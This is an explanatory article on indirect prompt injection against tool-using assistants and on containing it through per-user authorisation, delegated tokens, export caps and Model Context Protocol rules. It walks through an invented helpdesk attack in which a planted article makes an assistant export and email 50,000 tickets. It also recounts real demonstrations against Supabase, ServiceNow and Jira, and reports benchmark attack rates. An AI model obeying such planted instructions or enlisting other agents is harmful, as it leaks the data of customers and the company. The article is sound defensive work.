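# Authorising tool calls and limiting outbound actions in AI assistants that read untrusted content

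## How a retrieved document can misuse an assistant's tools

An AI assistant for office work usually combines a language model, which produces text, with tools, which are ordinary programs that search a document store, open a customer's record, change a file or send an email. The model proposes an action and the other software carries it out. This arrangement also lets text that the assistant reads affect what it does. If somebody plants a command in an article or an email and the model follows it, the assistant may copy private data and send it to a stranger, using access that a company gave it for legitimate work. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers have trained recent models to resist it, with considerable success, but the resistance still sometimes fails, and a separate set of controls exists to limit the damage when it does.

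### The tool-calling loop

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces a continuation. It cannot open a database or send a message by itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers enable it to use tools. They show the model definitions of the available tools, the model outputs a structured request, and a host program carries it out. The result may influence what the model does next. The request, known as a tool call, names a tool and supplies arguments, for example the export tool and a filter that selects certain tickets.

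The loop starts when a user types a question. The host program assembles a context from the operator's standing instructions, the tool definitions and the question. The model produces a search call with keywords, and the host runs the search and appends the articles it finds to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and produces either another call or an answer, which ends the loop. Retrieved content is everything that enters the context through such calls, including articles, tickets, emails, web pages and the results of other tools.

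The model never accesses the database or the mail server directly. It proposes a call, and ordinary code always receives the request and could refuse it before executing it. Surapani and colleagues base their whole analysis on this step. Earlier text also stays in the model's context, so a paragraph retrieved by the first search can still influence a call made ten steps later.

Agent tools are now common. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. A growing share of these tools can take actions instead of only reading information.

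### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written program passes a customer's name to a database in a slot reserved for values, and the database stores whatever is in that slot without executing it, even if it is a valid database command. A language model has no such slot and receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of a retrieved article as one long sequence of word fragments. The host can mark where each part begins, and developers can train the model to give some parts more weight than others. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences on authorising tool calls, lists three such training methods, *StruQ*, *Instruction Hierarchy* and *SecAlign*, among earlier defences. But training produces only a tendency, stronger for some wordings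 than for others, rather than a rule that software enforces.

Better training would not entirely remove the difficulty, because legitimate tasks require the assistant to use instructions it finds. A help article consists mostly of instructions, and a support worker who asks how to fix an error wants the assistant to use them. In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, a user asks an assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The assistant has to search for the file's identifier and use the result in its next call. The same search result might also contain a line requesting that a copy be sent to an outside address. Using the identifier fills in a detail of the user's request, while sending the copy adds an action the user never asked for. The assistant can distinguish the two only by checking them against the user's request, because the grammar of the text doesn't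 separate them.

Removing every command from retrieved content would therefore break the assistant. A second model that looks for malicious commands has to read the same text, so attackers can manipulate it too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

An injected instruction is text that an attacker places in retrieved content so that the model will treat it as a command. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its published account of how it tested the model, gives the example of an email whose hidden text requests the last month of internal messages. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, and if the attack works, the assistant forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email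 can be sent to a thousand inboxes and will work on every susceptible assistant that summarises it.

The definition has borderline cases. If an honest author writes "export your tickets before upgrading" and a model wrongly acts on it, the export is unwanted, but it is not an injection because there was no attacker. If a user pastes a stranger's hostile email into the chat, the text is part of the user's message rather than retrieved content, though the danger is much the same. A user who tells the assistant to do whatever an article says lets the article's writer decide what the assistant does. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* explicitly excludes this last case from its scope.

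### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, in which a party tricks a program that has more rights into using them on that party's behalf. The term comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in that directory, as the output file. The compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to tell on whose behalf it was using that permission.

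An assistant under injection is in the compiler's position. Surapani and colleagues describe the attack as a bypass of authorisation, in which untrusted content from a tool borrows the authority of the human user. That description separates two things which are easy to run together. Influence is the extent to which a piece of text caused the model to propose a tool call. Authority is the right to decide that the call should happen, and it comes from the user and from the operator who set the assistant up. Retrieved content may have a great deal of influence, often for good reason, and no authority at all. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* puts the point as a formula: a violation at step *t* is a call *c* for which

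$$\text{Execute}(c_t) \land \neg\,\text{Permitted}_U(c_t)$$

holds, where *U* is the user's request and the test of permission also takes account of the legitimate steps already completed. In words, the call ran and nothing in the request authorised it. Where the idea for the call came from does not appear in the formula.

A valid login is poor evidence that a request is legitimate in this attack. The assistant itself sends the request to the ticket database with its own credentials, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password, and a check that verifies only the caller's identity will let the request through.

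### An attack on a helpdesk, step by step

In this invented example, a company helpdesk holds 50,000 tickets from 400 customers. Dana, a support worker, is allowed to see 900 of those tickets. Her assistant has tools to search help articles, read tickets, export tickets to a file, comment on tickets and send email. It calls these tools through a service account, a shared identity with its own permissions that the assistant uses no matter who is asking. This account can access all 50,000 tickets. The knowledge base contains staff articles and a community section where members of the public can post. Two days ago, an attacker added an article to that section.

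1. The attacker's article deals with a common sign-in error. Most of it is sound advice, so that the search tool ranks it well and human readers find nothing odd. One paragraph addresses AI assistants and directs them to export tickets and mail the file to an address outside the company.
2. Dana asks her assistant how to fix the sign-in error in a customer's ticket.
3. The model proposes a search. The host program runs it and appends the results, the community article among them, to the context.
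4. On the next pass the model treats the planted paragraph as part of the job. It proposes an export with no restriction on which customers to include.
5. The host receives a well-formed request from an account that has the right to export, and runs it. A file of 50,000 tickets now exists inside the helpdesk. No outsider can read it yet.
6. The model proposes an email to the outside address with the file attached, and the mail tool sends it.
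7. The model answers Dana's question, correctly, and cites the article. She thanks it and closes the ticket.

The model errs in steps 4 and 6. The software around it errs in steps 5 and 6 by carrying out two calls that Dana never requested, one of them on 49,100 tickets she has no right to see. Neither call looks unusual on its own, since support staff export tickets and email attachments all day. The attacker has done nothing since posting the article and does not know Dana exists. Any of her colleagues could have triggered the same sequence by asking about the same error.

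*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* counts an attack as successful only when a tool call produces a real external effect that the user did not authorise. Reading the article, drafting a plan to steal the tickets, or proposing a call that the host then refuses does not count. By that standard, the attack would have failed if the mail tool had refused the message in step 6, even though the model had followed the attacker's instructions completely.

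### Containment

Blocking that email would be containment, which means limiting the harm when the model follows an injected instruction. Prevention means trying to keep the model from following the instruction at all, by training it or by removing suspicious text before the model reads it. Detection means noticing that an attack is under way or has already happened.

One way to classify a control is to assume that the attacker writes the model's output directly, and ask what the control still does. Model training and screening of incoming articles would then do nothing. A rule in the mail tool against sending ticket files outside the company would still hold. An alert to the security team would still go off, but it would only report the loss unless a person or a program stopped the email before it left.

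Real products combine these approaches. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, uses both probes and a classifier. The probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that resembles an injected instruction, so they use detection to support prevention. The classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls before they run, which is a form of containment. But it makes a learned judgement about each call, so an attacker who controls the model's output can look for a wording that it accepts. Rewording a call won't get it past a fixed rule about addresses, though such a rule will also block some emails that Dana has good reason to send.

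Containing tool calls does not prevent harm done through the assistant's answers. If the planted paragraph had only caused the assistant to give Dana bad advice, there would have been no tool call to refuse.

### The expected loss

A simple expression shows what each kind of control can achieve. For one request in which the assistant reads the planted article, the expected number of tickets lost is

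$$E[\text{loss}] = p_{\text{obey}} \times p_{\text{allow}} \times N$$

where *p*<sub>obey</sub> is the chance that the model obeys the instruction, *p*<sub>allow</sub> is the chance that the surrounding software lets through every call the theft needs (here the export and the email), and *N* is the number of records that those calls can reach and send.

Suppose the model obeys 1% of the time. With the service account and no checks, *p*<sub>allow</sub> is 1 and *N* is 50,000, so the expected loss is 500 tickets per request. If permission checks limited the export to the 900 tickets that Dana may see, the expected loss would fall to 9 tickets per request. To get the same improvement from better training alone, the developer would have to make the model obey only 0.018% of the time.

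A single success is enough to lose the whole set, so repetition makes the first factor worse than it looks. If 100 support requests retrieve the article, and each has an independent 1% chance of setting off the theft, the probability that at least one does is about 63%.

The three factors depend on one another, and a calculation that treats them as independent will usually overstate how well the defence works. Suppose half of all injected instructions are crude and half are well disguised as routine work. The model never obeys the crude ones and obeys 2% of the disguised ones. The checking software would block every call resulting from a crude instruction and allow every call resulting from a disguised one. On average, the model obeys 1% of instructions and the software would allow 50% of the calls, so multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 0.5%. The true rate is 1%, because the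 model obeys only disguised instructions and the software allows all the calls they produce. *p*<sub>allow</sub> must therefore be the chance that a call is allowed given that the model has obeyed, and *N* the number of records sent given that the model has obeyed and the call has been allowed.

An attacker chooses the wording, and wording that makes the export look like part of Dana's job makes both the model and the checker more likely to let it through. The failure rates of Anthropic's two layers therefore do not necessarily multiply, even though an attack has to get past both. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat them independently because they act at different points, but the same wording can still help it past each one. The other factors are also related. A service account with broad rights raises both *p*<sub>allow</sub> and *N*. A limit on export size lowers *N* but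 can raise *p*<sub>allow</sub>, since an attacker who knows the limit can ask for fewer tickets and be more likely to get them.

### How often current models obey

Researchers measure *p*<sub>obey</sub> by attacking assistants in test environments. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, runs an assistant with working tools in simulated settings such as an office mailbox or an online bank. Each attack test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and plants an instruction to carry out that goal in text the assistant must read to do the task. AgentDojo checks what the tools did, so a model that only mentions the planted text has not failed. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the attacker's goal is carried out. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completes. Both figures are needed to judge a defence, because an assistant that refused every call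 would score zero on both. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more heavily on third-party information that the assistant encounters as it works. Such tasks are harder for defences that work by ignoring retrieved text.

The most comparable figures for current commercial models come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, and kept the attacks that worked on several models. The version that Anthropic used has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, with goals such as stealing private data, destroying data and making payments. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

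| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The two OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which used 1,810 attacks and a version of Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic left out its protections specific to prompt injection. Small differences between the companies' rows therefore mean little. Most of the other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison fell between 24% and 53%.

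These success rates at the top of the table are low, and the one closest to Dana's case is lower still. In scenarios where the model calls tools, rather than writing code or operating a screen with a mouse, attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.0% after 15 attempts. If every helpdesk ran that model and every attacker reused known attacks, containment would add little protection.

Neither condition holds. Helpdesks answer many routine questions, so they have an incentive to use cheap, fast models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work, remained less resistant to hidden commands on the Gray Swan benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. In other tests, it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models.

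Newer models don't always resist injection better. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to injection than Opus 4.7 until it added safeguards around the model. In tests of assistants that operate a web browser, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios with Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. An operator who upgrades the model behind an assistant can't assume that *p*<sub>obey</sub> has gone down.

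An assistant can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and Astra unintentionally disclosed data in 4.3% of cases. A control that limits where ticket files can go would prevent some of these disclosures.

### What attackers achieve when they adapt

A fixed set of attacks tests a model only against attacks that somebody has already written, and the results change when the set does. When Opus 5 launched, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's later card reports 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the data. The new attacks probably explain most of the increase. Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and cites Nasr and colleagues' 2025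 study *The Attacker Moves Second*, which found that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection.

An adaptive attacker revises each attempt based on the result of the last, and Gray Swan's tool Shade automates this process. For Anthropic's tests of coding assistants, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Fable 5.1, the model with the lowest rate in the table above, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes switched on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, across 18 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did far better on the same test: Shade succeeded in 7 scenarios without probes and 5 with them. So both trained resistance and filtering help, and a good score on one benchmark doesn't reliably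 predict the score on another.

If every attempt against Fable 5.1 with probes had the same 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 98% of scenarios, or 39 of the 40. Fewer than half of the scenarios broke, so the successes must be concentrated in some scenarios that fail repeatedly, while others withstand every Shade attempt. A helpdesk operator cannot easily tell which group the helpdesk belongs to, and an average rate cannot be used to find out.

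OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found a successful injection against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then trained Astra against attacks of this kind, and Astra resisted 99.79% of them in internal tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is progress, but the tests come from the same approach as the training, so the 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is the more cautious figure to plan with. Attacks are also more likely to succeed when repeated. VentureBeat reported that for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single attack on an assistant operating a graphical screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt the figure had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

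Anthropic reasonably objects that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, since real attackers seldom know the system they are targeting and each failed attempt makes discovery more likely. Both points apply somewhat less to the helpdesk. Anyone can post in its community section, so an attacker can leave up several articles with different wordings. The attacker can tell whether one has worked by checking whether an email with an attachment reaches the outside address. Each article can also take effect whenever a support worker asks about the error it describes, with no further work by the attacker. The real *p*<sub>obey</sub> for such a helpdesk is probably well below Shade's results and above those for a fixed list of old attacks. That range is too wide to rely on when 50,000 tickets are at risk.

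## Checking each tool call against the user's own permissions

An operator can limit what the model reaches when it follows a planted instruction, even without knowing exactly how often that will happen. In the helpdesk attack, the export included 49,100 tickets that Dana has no right to see. The assistant could reach them only because it logged in to the ticket system with its own account, which can open everything there.

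### Whose permissions count

Per-user authorisation means allowing a tool call only if the person the assistant is serving may do that action on that data. For a user *u*, an action *a* and a set of records *R*, the rule is

$$\text{Allow}(u, a, R) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{may}(u, a, r) \ \text{ for every } r \in R$$

The software may let a call through only if the user has the right to do that action on every record it touches. If the assistant uses a service account, the ticket system checks the assistant's shared identity instead of the user's, so the check passes no matter who asked.

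Service accounts are popular because the developer only has to set up one credential, and it works even when nobody is logged in. Large cloud platforms also encourage this pattern. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where an agent runs under a service role. The platform checks every call against that role's permissions but doesn't consider which user made the request. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's and Microsoft's platforms.

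The rule makes the user's permission necessary for a tool call but not always sufficient, because an operator may want the assistant to do less than its user can. For example, a helpdesk administrator might be allowed to delete customer records while the operator forbids the assistant from deleting them for anyone.

It isn't always obvious who *u* is. A job that summarises new tickets overnight has no user present. The operator can run it with the rights of whoever scheduled it, or give it its own account, limited to that job. If an assistant replies to customers automatically, it is serving the customer who wrote the ticket, so that customer's rights should apply, not the support team's. If Dana asks the assistant a question in a group chat, her colleagues will read the answer too. If the assistant checked only Dana's rights, it would disclose her customers' tickets to people who can't open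 them, so it should use only records that everyone in the chat may read.

### One export, from sign-in to log

The ticket system can apply Dana's rights only if it has reliable evidence that a request is made on her behalf. That evidence is usually an access token, a short piece of data that a trusted server signs and the host program attaches to the request. Programs obtain these tokens through OAuth, the standard that lets one program use a person's data in another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another that suits a particular system.

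Suppose Dana wants a file of the 30 tickets that one of her customers opened last month.

1. Dana signs in through the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. The host program receives a signed statement of who she is and keeps it out of the model's context.
2. She asks for the file, and the model proposes an export call with the customer and the month as its filter.
3. The host sends Dana's signed statement and the assistant's own credential to the company's authorisation server, and requests a token for the ticket system.
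4. The server checks that this assistant may act for Dana and issues a token that expires in five minutes.
5. The host attaches the token to the export call and sends it.
6. The ticket system verifies the signature and the expiry time. It then checks the action (may Dana export at all?), the object (may she export from the ticket store, rather than from billing?) and the rows. For the rows, it adds a condition to the database query, so that only tickets Dana may see can come back.
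7. The ticket system logs the export under both names, Dana's and the assistant's, with the filter and the number of tickets.

The token in step 4 would contain these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Dana | Determines whose rights apply |
| `act` (actor) | Helpdesk assistant | Identifies the program making the call |
| `aud` (audience) | Ticket system | Lets every other system reject the token |
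| `scope` | Read and export tickets | Limits the kinds of action |
| `exp` (expiry) | Five minutes after issue | Limits how long a stolen token works |

Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the token shows that the assistant is acting for Dana. They contrast it with impersonation, in which the token names only Dana and the ticket system can't tell her from the assistant. The row check gives the same result either way, but delegation lets the operator write a rule for the assistant alone, such as a lower export limit than Dana's own. It also lets an investigator separate the exports Dana made from those the assistant made for her. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions back to a human sponsor in all their systems.

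Token exchange has some gaps. The standard makes naming both parties optional, so the authorisation server decides whether to do it. If the assistant hands the job to a second assistant, the token can list the whole chain, but under the standard, the ticket system should base its decision only on Dana and the current actor. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the company cancels Dana's login, the token that the assistant already holds may keep working until it expires. This is a good reason to give tokens a short lifetime, and those in the standard's examples last between one minute and one hour. Products may also name the actor in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal to fix this, notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent delegation relationships across the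 main kinds of token.

Step 6 also requires choosing how to handle calls that exceed the user's permissions. The planted export had no filter, so it covered all 50,000 tickets. The ticket system could refuse the export or narrow it to the 900 tickets that Dana may see. Refusing would stop this attack, but the attacker could reword the article to request every ticket the current user can open. Most databases with row rules narrow the query, and the figures below are based on narrowing.

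### Why the check belongs outside the model

Surapani and colleagues would not rely on the model to decide which tickets it may export for Dana, even though it would be easier to tell the model which tickets Dana may see and instruct it to export no others. This is partly because nobody can verify a trained model's behaviour against every hostile input, and the model leaves no record of its decisions for an auditor to examine. They also point to reward hacking, in which a system trained towards a measurable goal satisfies the measure while defeating its purpose. They accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, and they treat it as a useful first filter.

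For the helpdesk, the risk of injection is enough reason to check permissions in the ticket system's ordinary code rather than in the model. The model has already read the attacker's paragraph when it considers the export. If that paragraph can cause the model to try to steal tickets, it can also lead the model to conclude that Dana has the right to export them. The ticket system's code never reads the paragraph. Its permission rules can have bugs, but a bug there gives the same wrong result every time, so a tester can find it and a programmer can fix it.

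Even when the check is in ordinary code, a developer can accidentally leave the decision to the model. If the model fills in the export tool's argument for the user's name, an instruction in the article could make it enter an administrator's name. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* addresses a similar weakness in servers that keep data for each user between requests. It advises taking the user's identity from the verified token, not from anything the client supplies. The same applies to any other fact the rule depends on, such as Dana's role, the customers assigned to her or the sensitivity of a ticket.

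### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six points where software can intercept a tool call on its way to the data. The following table covers the three that matter most to a helpdesk.

| Position | Information available there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model, in the host program | The user's request, the retrieved content, the proposed tool and its arguments | No record of who may see which ticket; a call that takes another route avoids it |
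| In a gateway between the assistant and its tools | The tool, its arguments and the contents of the token | Usually no access to the conversation |
| In the ticket system | Each ticket and its access rules | No access to the conversation; with a service account, no user's name either |

A check near the model generally has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision than a check near the data. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A guard in the host program can connect the proposed email with the invitation if it has tracked where the email's contents came from. But if a second agent calls the mail tool directly, the guard never receives the call. A gateway in front of the mail service receives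 every email, but its only information is a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either refuse all outside email or let this one through.

The row check belongs in the ticket system, where the access rules are already stored and change whenever a manager reassigns a customer. A copy of the rules in the gateway would be out of date after each change until it was updated. The ticket system also receives every request, whether from the assistant, a web page or a script, so none can bypass the check.

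A gateway is still useful for coarser jobs, such as deciding which staff may use the export tool or counting exports across several systems. It may also be the only option for an old ticket system that accepts only one shared account. The gateway then has to add Dana's row condition to each query itself. This works, but the gateway's credential covers all 50,000 tickets, so any query it fails to restrict properly can reach all of them.

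### Filtering what the assistant can find

Search needs the same check at an earlier stage. Companies commonly build a search tool's index with a service account that reads every document, so the index contains text from documents that Dana can't open. Permission-filtered retrieval gives the model only the passages that the person asking may read. The filter has to run before the text enters the context, because once the model has read a forbidden ticket, it can paraphrase the contents in its answer to Dana, and checks on later tool calls won't prevent that.

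The filter works much better inside the search than after it. Dana is allowed to see 900 of the 50,000 tickets, or 1.8%. If the search tool finds the ten best matches among all the tickets and then removes those she isn't allowed to see, about five searches in six will return nothing, assuming good matches are spread evenly. If the tool searches only her 900 tickets, it returns the ten best of those.

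To filter quickly, the index usually keeps its own copy of the access rules, which can be out of date. If a manager takes a customer away from Dana at noon and the index updates at midnight, her assistant can still find that customer's tickets for twelve hours. The host can close this gap by checking the ten chosen results against the ticket system's current rules before passing them to the model. Stored answers also need care, because an answer prepared for an administrator may contain text that Dana shouldn't read.

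None of this keeps out the attacker's article. The filter checks only whether the user may read an article, regardless of the writer's intent. Every support worker may read the community section, where the attacker's article is posted, so the filter correctly lets it through.

### Reading, exporting and sending as separate rights

Many systems treat exporting as a form of reading, so anyone who can open a ticket can download it. That made some sense when people opened tickets by hand, because 900 of them would take days, but an assistant can export them all in seconds. To limit this, the operator can grant reading, exporting and sending as separate rights. Dana may then read her 900 tickets, export a limited number of them, and send files only to certain recipients.

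Standard permissions are often too coarse for this. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the contents. They recommend that tools make such distinctions themselves. For example, a mail tool would treat drafting a message differently from sending it, and an outside recipient differently from a colleague.

Suppose the operator limits exports through the assistant to 50 tickets per person per day. With the earlier assumption that the model obeys the planted instruction 1% of the time, and supposing that the export and the email both go through, the three arrangements compare as follows:

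| Arrangement | Most tickets in one stolen file | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | 50,000 | 500 |
| Dana's own rights | 900 | 9 |
| Dana's own rights and a cap of 50 | 50 | 0.5 |

The export cap should apply per day, because with a per-call cap the model could collect all 900 tickets in 18 calls. The model could also get around a cap on the export tool alone by opening tickets one at a time with the reading tool and pasting them into an email. The operator should therefore limit reads too, but more loosely, since a support worker may need to read dozens of tickets in a day.

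The cap also reduces the harm by less than it reduces the number of stolen tickets, because some tickets are more valuable than others. An attacker who can take only 50 will ask for those that contain passwords or card numbers. The cap also applies to each person separately. If the attack in the article works on ten support workers with different customers, the attacker gets up to 500 tickets in a day, compared with up to 9,000 without the cap.

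An honest user will occasionally need more than 50 tickets, for example for a quarterly report. Dana can then export them by hand in the ticket system, where no retrieved article influences the export. The operator can allow this because the token identifies the assistant as the actor, which lets the ticket system apply the lower limit only to the assistant's calls.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

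Many assistants now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, so its rules affect how much of this protection a helpdesk must build itself. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current revision dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. Tool servers that communicate over the web should follow its rules if they support authorisation. Servers that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the assistant should instead take their credentials from their environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file.

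For servers that follow the rules, the strictest requirements concern where a token is valid. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token meant for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token to the systems behind it, so the tool server needs a separate token to call the ticket database. According to the security guidance, forwarded tokens let clients avoid controls such as rate limits and can make the database's log attribute a request to the wrong program.

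Several other protections are only recommendations. Authorisation servers should issue short-lived tokens, and clients should request only the permissions they need. For example, a client can start with permission to read tickets. When it first tries to export, the server refuses and names the missing permission, and the client requests a token that includes it. The protocol's term for this is step-up authorisation.

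Step-up would give Dana only limited protection. When the client requests a token with more permissions, it should include the ones it already had so that it doesn't lose them. After one legitimate export, her assistant may therefore keep the right to export for as long as it can use or renew the token, even after it has read the planted article. And if the server doesn't tell the client which permissions to request at the start, the client requests every permission the server lists.

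The rules also don't control which tickets each user can read. The security guidance lists relying on a token's permissions without further checks on the server as a common mistake, but the server's developer has to write those checks. Surapani and colleagues add that the token doesn't carry the identity of the human sponsor, and that the rules govern only the connection between client and server. A tool server could verify Dana's token correctly and then query the ticket database through a shared account that can read all 50,000 tickets.

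*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an official extension to Model Context Protocol, lets a company's identity provider decide which staff may use which tool servers. When Dana's assistant needs access, the provider checks company policy and issues a signed statement, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the statement as short-lived and limited to a particular user, client and server, much like the token in Dana's export. If Dana leaves, the company can cut off, from one place, her access to every tool server.

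WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that the extension became stable in June 2026 and that servers from Atlassian, Supabase and other firms accept it. The extension is never active by default, and it controls only whether Dana may use the ticket server. The server must still determine which tickets she may see.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides software developers with databases that support row-level security, meaning rules on each table that set who may read which rows. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis used Supabase's product to show what can happen when an assistant's credential is exempt from these rules.

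Willison describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, a programming assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's tool server, using a role called `service_role`, which bypasses the rules restricting access to rows. In one ticket, the attacker has instructed the assistant to read a private table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Cursor does so, and the attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

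Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a data leak through the tool server, and that the server doesn't bypass row-level security, which stays fully enforced. But it conceded that the server may run at a higher privilege depending on its purpose, and that it did so in this demonstration. The two accounts are consistent because the database enforced its rules, but those rules let `service_role` read everything, so the owner of the tokens was no better protected than if there had been no rules.

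Supabase acknowledged that its earlier defences had reduced the risk without eliminating it. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. The company now advised developers never to connect AI agents directly to production data, the live records of real customers. That advice would protect a developer who is testing an app, but a helpdesk assistant needs live tickets. Supabase's plans were more relevant to that case. They included a tool server that applies a database's existing permissions and row rules, and access tokens limited to particular tools and data.

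Row rules would have stopped the theft if Cursor had connected with the rights of a support worker who can read only tickets. The developer's own rights might still have allowed it, since developers can often read every table in the systems they build.

### Do the user's own rights make an injection harmless?

The argument for relying on per-user authorisation alone is roughly that every call runs with the user's rights, so an injected instruction can cause no harm that the user couldn't already have caused. On this view, the company accepted that risk when it gave the user those rights.

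Up to a point this is correct. If the ticket system enforces Dana's rights on every call, no wording in the article will get the attacker a 901st ticket. But the company accepted the risk of giving those rights to Dana, whom it hired and trained and can dismiss. When the injection works, a stranger decides how to use them. What the attacker gains is the difference between two sets of rights:

$$\text{Gain} = \text{Rights}_{\text{victim}} \setminus \text{Rights}_{\text{attacker}}$$

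A member of the public has no right to see any helpdesk tickets except perhaps a few of their own, so one who tricks Dana's assistant gains access to close to 900 tickets they shouldn't see.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on Now Assist, the AI product of the workplace software firm ServiceNow. Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and filed a ticket as that user. In its description, Costello instructed any agent reading it to copy the description of another, confidential ticket into this one, or to find other agents that could if it couldn't. An administrator then started an agent that reads and categorises tickets. It followed the instruction and enlisted another agent that could edit records. The low-privileged user then opened their own ticket and found the confidential text in it. ServiceNow's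 protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

The agents in this test ran with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not those of a service account with excessive rights. AppOmni reports that this is the default for Now Assist agents. The user was the administrator, who was allowed to read the confidential ticket, so per-user authorisation worked as intended but did not prevent the theft.

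ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and The Hacker News reports that the company then updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them, but ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour.

The argument also relies on the user's rights being modest. Administrators' rights aren't, and in other tests AppOmni got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. If a helpdesk administrator's assistant reads the planted article, a check against the administrator's rights permits all 50,000 tickets, exactly as the service account did. The attacker doesn't need to know who the administrators are, since the article can stay up until one of them asks about the sign-in error. Suppose 2% of the requests that retrieve it come from administrators and the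 rest come from workers with 900 tickets each. With no export cap, the average number of tickets within reach is

$$0.98 \times 900 + 0.02 \times 50{,}000 = 1{,}882$$

and the administrators account for 1,000 of them, more than half. The operator can bring this down by limiting what the assistant may do even for an administrator, or by giving administrators a second account with ordinary rights for everyday questions. AppOmni recommends dividing agents into separate teams, so that an agent which reads tickets can't enlist one with much greater powers.

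An attack can also succeed without an administrator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes a June 2025 demonstration by the security firm Cato Networks, using Atlassian's ticket software, Jira Service Management. An outsider submits a ticket with hidden instructions. When a support engineer handles the ticket with an assistant connected to Atlassian's tool server, the assistant carries out the instructions with the engineer's access. It copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The outsider never connects to the tool server, and the Cato researchers describe the engineer as having acted as a proxy.

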